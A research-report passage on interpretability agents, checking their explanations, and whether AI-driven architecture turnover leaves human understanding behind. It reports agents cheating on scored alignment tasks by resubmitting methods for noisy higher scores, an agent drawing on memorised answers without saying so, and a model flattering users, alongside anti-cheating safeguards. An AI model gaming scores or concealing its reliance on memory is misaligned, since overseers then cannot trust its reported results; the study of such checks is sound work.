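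*SAGE* (2025) splits this work among four language models. One proposes explanations for a feature, another writes text to test them, a third describes how the feature responded, and a fourth decides whether to accept, reject or refine each explanation. These steps repeat until an explanation is accepted. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses agents in a similar way to find and explain features in the smallest Gemma 2 model.

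Circuits are harder to interpret because an explanation has to cover how a component affects the rest of the model. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and asked it to say what each component did in six circuits that people had already found and explained, including the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small. The agent could look at attention patterns, apply the logit lens, patch activations and write its own prompts. At each step it listed three to five hypotheses and chose experiments to distinguish between them, averaging about 14 tool calls per component.

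GPT-5 then compared the agent's explanations with the published ones. The agent looked competitive with the human experts, though it didn't consistently match them. A simpler system, which read one fixed batch of results and answered in a single pass, did about as well. Either the agent's extra experiments added little, or the comparison couldn't detect what they added.

### Why agreement with experts proves little

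Haklay and colleagues then checked whether the models already knew the published answers. When asked directly, without access to the network, Claude recited the name circuit from memory, including the layer and index of individual heads. During the experiments it had never mentioned recognising the task, and it mostly avoided the original paper's terms. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of knowing the circuit. On another task, Claude didn't recall the published answer but could still guess a similar algorithm.

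To see whether the agent used its evidence at all, they mixed real results with scrambled ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × real + α × scrambled

The agent sees the true data when α is 0 and noise when α is 1. Its accuracy barely fell until α passed 0.7, then dropped sharply. The drop shows that Claude was not simply reciting from memory. Accuracy may have held up until then because the agent filled the gaps from memory or because it could still see the pattern through the noise, and the test can't separate these explanations.

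The human answers were not always right either. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but over 150 ordinary passages, the head attended most strongly to the previous token only 42 per cent of the time. An agent that reported this accurately would score lower for disagreeing with the experts.

Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a check that needs no human answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They swapped each pair's QK weights (where a head reads) and, separately, its OV weights (what it writes). The distance between two heads is the average change in the model's next-token probabilities over the two swaps. Good groupings put heads that are close together in the same group, which the silhouette score measures:

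silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

For each head, a is its average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.4 scores 0.75. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives average scores for heads in five of the tasks.

| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent | Single pass |
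|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

On this check, the agent did better than chance but worse than the experts on every task. Even the experts' groups scored close to zero on coloured objects, so either those heads do not divide neatly or the measure misses what separates them. Scores varied considerably from run to run. The swap tests only whether heads belong together, so a coherent group could still have the wrong description.

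### Circuits with known answers

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided both memorised and mistaken answers by using networks whose workings people had chosen in advance. The networks came from an existing benchmark, which converts short programs into transformer weights, then retrains each network so that its weights look natural while each part keeps its function. One program computes the running fraction of tokens that are "x", so for "a x b x" it returns 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. An MLP in the first layer marks each "x", and a head in the second averages the marks.

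Khan and colleagues gave their agent, HyVE, 84 such circuits and the location of every component. For each component, HyVE observed activations, proposed a role, and designed an intervention that could refute the proposal. If the intervention refuted it, HyVE started again. They ran HyVE with four language models.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
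| Correct role, out of five types | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of the written description, 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct account of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The role scores look better than they are because 72 of the 163 components have the same role, so an agent that always gave that answer would score 44 per cent. On the written descriptions, a stricter measure, even the best model's average grade was only slightly above partially correct. Two language models graded each description, and the lower grade counted. These grades agreed well with those two people gave on a sample.

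The stronger models mostly proposed sensible hypotheses. They failed more often at testing those hypotheses, because their plans were incomplete, their code broke or they left questions unresolved. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but nearly half of its code crashed.

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a natural circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B. Claude explained 8 of the 10 components correctly. That circuit had already been described in the literature, so Claude could have drawn on memory of it. The planted circuits avoid this problem but are very small, averaging about two components.

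### Agents that check the work, and agents that repair models

If agents produce explanations faster than people can read them, other agents may have to do some of the checking. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that re-runs a study's code, compares the results with the report, and tests the finding on new data or a new model. They applied it to 30 interpretability projects, 20 by agents and 10 by people.

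Over 90 per cent of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, often because of missing packages or errors in handling a transformer's internal values. The checker agreed with human reviewers more than 80 per cent of the time. It found 67 of the 87 problems the reviewers found, and 51 they had missed. Versions of the checker that could not run the code agreed with the reviewers only about 45 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that reading a report is a poor substitute for repeating the experiment.

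Two things make the 51 extra problems less impressive. A project passed a check only if it passed in all three of the checker's runs, so one false alarm was enough to fail it. If a sound project failed one run in 20 by mistake, it would fail the check about 14 per cent of the time. The human reviewers were also three of the paper's authors, with one assigned to each project.

In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, an Oxford research agenda from January 2026, Barez proposes a system in which an outside expert helps correct a model. In his example, a doctor asks an AI system why it suggested iron deficiency and learns that it relied on an assumption about the patient's age group, which the doctor knows doesn't hold for this patient. An agent then finds the components responsible, chooses an editing method, changes the model permanently and checks for side effects.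 Barez says that nobody has built the full system.

His proposed standard for an explanation is whether it helps an expert notice a mistake. That is easier to measure than faithfulness to the network, but an explanation can meet this standard without being faithful. A doctor might catch a bad diagnosis thanks to an explanation that misdescribes how the model reached it. Checking whether the edit fixes the error gives some protection, but a successful fix doesn't prove that the explanation is right, as with the attention heads that passed the repair test and failed the transfer test.

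Anthropic's automated alignment researchers do a different job, and they show how well agents can do when success can be measured with a number. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and flattery. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The score was the geometric mean of the improvement on several benchmarks, so a method that closed 60 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero, not the arithmetic mean of 40 per cent.

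The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven problems for which experienced human researchers submitted ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison.

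The agents changed the model's behaviour without explaining it. On jailbreaks, they borrowed from interpretability by editing a direction in the model's activity that researchers had linked to refusal in 2024. The rest of their work was mostly ordinary training to raise a score. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to problems that people can already measure, and warn that it may not extend to research where flawed human judgement would let errors through. Explaining an unfamiliar network is that kind of research.

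### Whether an agent can handle an unfamiliar architecture

No published study seems to show an agent adapting interpretability tools to an architecture that lacked them. The circuit agents of Haklay and colleagues and of Khan and colleagues both worked on transformers and relied on TransformerLens, which already names every head and layer. Even with that help, HyVE's code often failed.

The nearest thing to an exception is doubleAI's claim that its agent, working on the small open-source language model project nanochat, builds its own toolkit for reading a network's internal state during training. The agent aims to find out what the network isn't learning and fix it, and the natural test is whether the network improves. A tool can pass that test while giving a crude or partly wrong picture of how the network works.

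Agents that can write a working new layer, as ASI-Arch's did, can probably also write an equivalent of MambaLens to record what happens in it. Deciding what to measure is harder. One study of copying in Mamba, for example, tested for a record in the place where a transformer would keep it. An agent that learned interpretability from papers about transformers could easily make the same choice and get a misleading result that looks like a real finding.

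### How people could check its explanations

An agent tested on a new architecture can't have memorised its circuits, but it can still guess, because induction and name-copying are likely to turn up in some form in any language model. Scrambling the experimental results, as Haklay and colleagues did, requires no knowledge of the architecture and would expose an agent that gives the same explanation regardless of the evidence.

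People could also test the agent on networks built in the new architecture whose algorithms are already known. The benchmark that Khan and colleagues used converts programs only into transformers, so someone would have to write a new converter or train small models to follow a chosen algorithm. This would take some work for each architecture, but it would show the agent's error rate before anyone relied on its account of a real model. The swap test would have to change more, since it assumes separate heads with separate reading and writing weights.

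Chen and colleagues' safeguards against cheating would work for interpretability agents with almost no changes. Their agents had to describe each method before seeing any results, and the system then froze the description. A separate program did the scoring, and the agents couldn't access some of the test data. Even so, 39 of 1,601 attempts involved cheating, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted the same method in case a noisy score came out higher. An interpretability agent could do the equivalent by running an analysis many times and reporting the tidiest grouping. To prevent this, people could require the agent to commit to a prediction, such as "replacing this part of the memory will change the answer from Lucas to Isaac", and have a separate program test that prediction once on prompts the agent had never seen.

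An explanation could pass all of these checks and still be incomplete, as the name circuit in GPT-2 small was. Wang and colleagues searched for the cases on which their explanation did worst. Agents could do this far more often than people can, provided that the agent looking for gaps is not the one that wrote the explanation.

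## Would faster turnover keep understanding permanently behind?

If AI agents begin replacing deployed architectures much faster than people have, people might never catch up with the systems they use. That worry could mean three different things:

- People always understand the newest system last.
- Developers replace each system before its tools mature.
- The gap between the systems in use and the systems people understand grows without limit.

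People almost inevitably understand the newest system last, since nobody can trace a circuit in a network that doesn't exist yet. There are exceptions, though. Researchers published a tested circuit for the LSTM a year before one for the older convolutional network. This lag need not be harmful. People have taken the diabetes drug metformin for over 70 years although, as Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* points out, researchers still don't fully understand how it works. They trust it because of a long history of experiments and clinical trials.

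Replacing an architecture before the tools mature is more serious, because interpretability could then never help check a system while people relied on it. This has already happened once in language processing, where transformers replaced LSTMs before anyone had published an LSTM circuit.

The claim that the gap grows without limit is much stronger than the other two and doesn't follow from them. Suppose a new architecture arrives every 6 months and each takes 8 months to understand. If a separate team starts on each one as it arrives, people are always one or two architectures behind, so the gap is permanent but never grows. If a single team works through them all in order, the gap does grow, and the tenth architecture is understood 26 months after it arrives. But that team could skip to the newest architecture whenever it finished one. It would then miss every fourth architecture and understand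 each of the others within 12 months of its arrival.

The lag measured in months grows without limit only if each architecture takes longer to understand than the last, or if researchers insist on studying every one. The lag measured in architectures can also grow because new ones appear more often. If a new one appeared every month, an 8-month lag would leave researchers eight architectures behind.

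### The argument for replacement before understanding

The case for the middle claim, that developers will replace each system before its tools mature, needs four premises:

1. Architectures replace one another faster as AI takes over their design.
2. Each change breaks the existing interpretability tools.
3. Researchers build new tools more slowly than developers change architectures.
4. Developers deploy new architectures without waiting for the tools.

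If all four hold, no architecture's tools mature while it is in use. If old tools keep working, or if developers wait for new ones, the conclusion does not follow, no matter how fast turnover is.

### Whether architectures are turning over faster

In June 2026 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, warned in *Science* that people are losing their grasp of how AI works. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* quotes them as saying that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems in "recursive cycles that can outpace human understanding". They are concerned about what TechRadar describes as operational opacity, where people can see what a system produces but find it increasingly hard to explain how. They think partial understanding is useful, especially if it catches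 risks early, and that people don't need to understand every parameter.

Their description covers much more than architecture. An AI system can refine another by choosing its training data, rewriting its training code or running its tests, none of which changes the network's architecture. The new weights need new dictionaries, but the tools still run. There is little evidence that architectures themselves are being replaced faster. No developer seems to have confirmed that a deployed language model uses a design proposed by an AI agent. Complete replacement has slowed down. LSTMs were the leading design in machine translation for about two years, and transformers have been the standard for language models for eight.

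Partial replacement of architectures has sped up, though. Since 2024, developers have released models that combine recurrent layers with attention and models with altered residual streams. Whether these changes count as turnover depends on how badly each one breaks existing interpretability tools.

*Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities*, a LessWrong sequence by mfatt and collaborators, describes a scenario in which people merely manage a codebase that AI systems write. Those systems adopt new architectures without regard for whether a person could interpret them, which leaves interpretability researchers working on outdated models. As a precedent, mfatt cites a 1996 experiment in which Adrian Thompson used a genetic algorithm to evolve a circuit on a reprogrammable chip to tell two audio tones apart. Parts of the chip were essential even though no wire connected them to the path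 from input to output. They worked through electromagnetic coupling with their neighbours, which engineers normally design circuits to avoid.

Thompson's circuit is good evidence that an automated search can find a solution outside the categories people use to analyse a system. It is weaker evidence about whether such solutions succeed commercially. The best designs from the ASI-Arch search mostly recombined already published parts. Faster turnover is therefore plausible, but nobody has measured it yet.

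### Whether a new architecture breaks the old tools

mfatt uses the word "substrate" for the environment in which a system runs and which the people studying it take for granted. A network's weights mean something only within an architecture, and the architecture runs on particular software and chips. Interpretability research assumes that these layers will stay still while capabilities improve, and mfatt thinks this is a bad bet.

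Their illustration is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. In principle the grid can run any computer program. But deeply understanding a complex program running on the grid would be little help in debugging the same program on an ordinary computer. Carrying an insight from one system to the other takes skilled work, and there is no general recipe for it.

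mfatt also points to Mamba. Its recurrence is mathematically equivalent to a kind of attention, yet researchers still had to alter their transformer tools before they could make use of the fact. That is true, but they did it within three months of Mamba's release, so the example also shows that translation can be cheap. mfatt accepts that the shifts so far have been minor and that researchers have made progress in reworking their methods. The fear is of a more drastic shift, one that would force them to start again.

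Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, is less worried. When a LessWrong reader wondered whether existing interpretability research would become obsolete if something other than the transformer led to human-level AI, Casper replied that this would be a problem, but that some methods don't depend on the model and others have close analogues for other architectures. He gave the example of ROME, a method for editing facts. ROME is specific to transformers, but its principles also apply to other architectures. These are causal tracing and editing a weight matrix by adding the product of one column and one row. By spring 2024, researchers were using ROME to edit facts in Mamba, which supports his view.

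The fullest case for transfer comes from a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Its writer supposes that the first AI capable of taking over is quite different from today's language models, and considers whether work on language models would still reduce the risk. The examples differ by much more than a new layer design, and include systems that learn mostly by updating a memory bank, hybrids that rely on symbolic software, and groups of agents far more capable than any one member. The post defines language models by how developers train them, so a Mamba language model would still count as one. If research transfers to the systems in the post's examples, it should transfer more easily to a new architecture.

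Tests that only look at behaviour transfer without modification, the writer argues, and so does the software for running them. For interpretability, the writer expects methods that split activity into a few active components to work for three reasons:

- A general AI doesn't need all its knowledge for any one task, so only a few components should matter at a time.
- A handful of active components is easier to follow than thousands, whatever the system.
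- Different AIs may learn similar representations, so researchers might translate an unfamiliar system's activity into terms they already know from language models.

The first two reasons don't depend on superposition, so they would still hold if Cammarata is right that neurons are mostly clean. Together they support the idea that some sparse description exists, but they don't show what form it takes or whether a given method will find it. For example, Young's features for the matrix memory of Qwen3.5 worked in the smallest model but not in a larger one. The comparisons of Mamba with transformers give the third reason some support, mainly for simple features.

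The post gives two reasons for doubt. Some research depends on quirks of language models, most clearly work on chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Different systems might also generalise differently, so a personality test that reliably picks out flattering language models could predict nothing about another kind of AI. The argument also depends on the assumptions that people can train the new system to do specific things and that it isn't wildly superhuman.

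Interpretability findings sometimes shape the next architecture. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state-space models, including Based. When designers build on a mechanism that researchers already understand, researchers know at least one thing to look for in the new design. An AI designer that reads the interpretability literature could do the same, although keeping the mechanism recognisable would not in itself improve a design's benchmark score.

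Most architecture changes, though not all, break some interpretability tools, and the repairs have taken from a few months to more than two years. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka warn that there is no guarantee that results will apply to larger, more advanced architectures.

### Whether the tools come more slowly

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe interpretation as difficult, laborious work that needs careful analysis by a human specialist. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "interpretability labor bottleneck" and treats it as the field's most pressing challenge. The book proposes having language models generate and test explanations of other models, including their own predecessors, and says this is probably the only route to complete transparency in systems with a trillion parameters.

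AI could speed up both the turnover of architectures and the work of understanding them. It seems to have sped up Cammarata's second look at GPT-2 XL, but Hindustan Times says it is too early to tell whether his approach will scale to the millions of neurons in frontier models.

AI may help architecture designers more than interpretability researchers. An agent can test a new layer by training a small model and get a score the same day. There is no equally good score for a proposed explanation, which can pass its tests and still be incomplete. It is unclear how much this matters, because the designer's score is also only a rough guide.

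The claim that interpretability tools are already falling further behind has little support. *Necessary, not sufficient*, a participant's notes from a debate on a BlueDot AI safety course, estimates the lag at months to years and says the gap appears to be widening. The notes give no data, and the course had assigned the writer's team to argue that interpretability will not lead to safe AI. The measured lags are short for Mamba and long for hybrids.

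A better argument in the notes is that a method that explains a model six months after release isn't a safety technique at release. How much that matters depends on how long the model stays in use afterwards.

### A simple model of the race

The model that follows is this report's own, and its numbers are invented. Let T be the turnover interval and L the lag from the adoption of an architecture until people understand it, by whichever milestone one prefers. The share of the architecture's life during which people understand it is

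share = (T − L) / T, or zero if L is greater than T

With a lag of 8 months, the share depends on turnover like this:

| Turnover interval | Months of understanding | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 16 | two thirds |
| 12 months | 4 | one third |
| 6 months | 0 | zero |

Shortening the interval from 24 months to 12 halves the share, and shortening it to 6 reduces the share to zero. A steady speed-up in turnover could therefore seem tolerable for some time before understanding disappeared altogether.

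Now suppose that AI makes everything s times faster, so that both quantities shrink together:

(T/s − L/s) / (T/s) = (T − L) / T

If design and interpretation speed up equally, the share of time in which people understand the current architecture stays the same. With 12 months between architectures and a lag of 8 months before each is understood, that share is one third. A fourfold speed-up in both shortens the interval to 3 months and the lag to 2, so the share is still one third. If AI speeds up design fourfold but interpretation only twofold, the interval is 3 months, the lag is 4 and the share is zero. On this measure, faster turnover puts people further behind only if interpretation speeds up less than design. Even with equal speed-ups, though, the period of understanding shrinks from four months to one, which may be too short for anyone to act on what they have learned.

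Some steps can't speed up without limit. A developer still has to train the new model, and people may still have to check what an AI says about it. Suppose that 3 months of the 12-month interval are a training run that can't get any shorter, and that some part of the 8-month lag is human checking. Then

T = 3 + 9/s

L = c + (8 − c)/s

where c is the number of months of human checking. The table compares one month of checking with four.

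| Speed-up | Interval | Lag, c = 1 | Share, c = 1 | Lag, c = 4 | Share, c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 8 | 33% | 8 | 33% |
| 3 times | 6 | 3.3 | 44% | 5.3 | 11% |
| 9 times | 4 | 1.8 | 56% | 4.4 | 0 |
| Unlimited | 3 | 1 | 67% | 4 | 0 |

Once AI does all the work it can, whether understanding keeps up with new architectures depends only on whether human checking takes less time than a training run. DeepSeek reports that training DeepSeek-V3 takes about two months on 2,000 GPUs, and a developer with more chips could cut that. Nobody seems to have published a minimum time for human checking. The months that the curve-detector team spent on InceptionV1 don't provide an estimate, because they included making the discoveries as well as checking them. People could hand the checking to agents too, but then the result would depend on how far they trust the agents.

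Training time might not set a minimum on the turnover interval either. mfatt describes systems that modify their own architecture with little human guidance, most likely during training but possibly after deployment. A system that did this while in use would need no new training run, so the interval could fall to days, and any checking by people would come too late. This is speculative, and mfatt's basic example, a transformer picking up a task from examples in its prompt, changes neither the architecture nor the weights.

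The model oversimplifies by treating understanding as all or nothing and assuming that an architecture disappears when its successor arrives. But old systems stay in use for a while, as LSTMs did in speech recognition, so late understanding can still be useful.

The answer also depends heavily on the milestone chosen. If the transformer's time as the standard design is counted from October 2018 to October 2026, researchers have had a tested circuit for about 60 per cent of it and general tooling for about 28 per cent. They have not had a full explanation of a deployed model at any point in that period.

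### Whether architecture is the real obstacle

That last figure suggests a reply to the whole argument. If nobody understands transformers after eight years, replacing them would lose very little.

Potts, an interpretability researcher who is generally optimistic about the field, conceded in August 2025 that he could not point to a case where interpretability had made AI safer. His example was the version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered users to an extreme degree. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions, all without circuit analysis. The situation has improved a little since then, if Anthropic's account of using natural language autoencoders to find faults before release is right.

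Interpretability tools can also fall behind when the architecture stays the same. mfatt imagines researchers who build good probes for a model's goals and plans. Developers then connect the model to external memory and other software, and its plans end up partly in the memory, which the probes don't cover.

Turnover isn't the only obstacle to understanding, or even the largest one at present, but it matters because understanding is still improving. Explanations of transformers have progressed from attention maps to graphs of a production model's reasoning, and they might reach a useful standard in another four years. Replacing the architecture in two years would prevent that, except for whatever understanding carried over.

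Architecture also affects what people can read without special tools. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one researcher at a frontier laboratory listed three milestones in the loss of interpretability. One is that people can't understand how the model works at all. Another is that the model stops using a chain of thought, leaving no interpretable reasoning to follow. The last is that the model achieves things in ways people can't comprehend and would fail to explain them even if it tried, just as a 10-year-old couldn't follow an explanation of how a language model works.

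On a strict view, large models have been past the first milestone since they appeared. A new architecture could do the most sudden damage through the loss of chain of thought. For example, a looped model can do more computation before each word, so it might rely less on writing out its steps. On the day it replaced the old model, people would then lose a source of evidence that they had never had to build tools for.

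The comprehension milestone is the most likely to produce a gap that grows without limit, because the lag itself would keep rising. Potts describes a sceptical view that faithful explanations grow more complex as systems do, until they are useless. He answers that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up. This is a good reason to keep trying, but it doesn't show that the explanations will be short enough for a person to follow. Biologists have also had a long time to study organisms that change little from one decade to the next.

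### Making deployment wait

The argument still assumes that developers will deploy new architectures without waiting for interpretability to catch up, and this is the premise people could most directly choose to change. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) reports growing support in industry and universities for the view in Amodei's essay, which it describes as treating understanding as "a prerequisite for safe deployment".

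In the model, suppose developers hold back every new architecture for d months while researchers work on it, where d is no longer than the lag. Then

share = (T − L + d) / T

If a new architecture arrives every 12 months and interpretability takes 8 months to catch up, delaying each release by 4 months raises the share of time that the newest released architecture is understood from one third to two thirds. Delaying by 8 months raises it to one. Delay works even when turnover is faster than the lag. If developers finish a new architecture every 6 months and hold each one back for 8, they still release one every 6 months, and each is understood by the time it is released. Several teams would have to work at once, and everyone would be using designs that were 8 months old.

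If only one developer waits, it may lose customers to those that don't. mfatt calls this disadvantage an "alignment tax" and expects competition to favour capable models over understandable ones. Competition might also push developers to restrict access to their designs or deliberately obscure them, which would slow outside researchers further. A laboratory can shorten the public wait by starting its own analysis before release, as Anthropic has done, but that doesn't help outsiders who want to check its conclusions.

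A rule binding on everyone would remove the disadvantage of waiting, if someone could say what the rule should require. The EU AI Act will require some explainability from high-risk systems, but *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) identifies verification as a central difficulty for this kind of regulation. A regulator would want credible evidence that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, and nobody can yet supply it, even for models whose weights are public. A rule to wait for understanding would currently mean either waiting indefinitely or accepting a weak standard of understanding.

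Regulators could check for tools more easily than for understanding. For example, a developer that released a hybrid model might have to supply software that reads the recurrent state at every token, along with trained dictionaries and a figure for how much of the model's activity the dictionaries fail to explain. That would not prove the model safe, but outsiders could start work on the first day instead of waiting, as they did for nine months with Gemma 3. Horvitz and West propose something similar for AI systems that help build themselves. According to TechRadar, they want such systems to produce explanations and supporting information that people can examine. People would still need independent ways to test those explanations, which could be fluent but wrong.

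Another approach is to shorten the lag by choosing architectures that are easier to interpret. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) attributes the opacity of today's networks to their dense connections, which let many features interact at once. Designers could restrict those connections, or make a network pass its reasoning through a layer of named concepts. If that brought the lag close to zero, the share would be close to one at any speed of turnover. But *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, reports that such models typically do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks. Barez and colleagues expect analysis after training to remain important in the medium term because deployed systems still use conventional dense designs. An AI agent searching for architectures could include interpretability in its score, but someone would first have to find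 a way to measure it.

Until there is a better option, Potts would judge a model's risk mainly by testing its behaviour, which works on any architecture. If his livelihood depended on the assessment, he writes, he would pay large and varied teams of people and AIs to expose the model's weaknesses. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and the settings become more adversarial.
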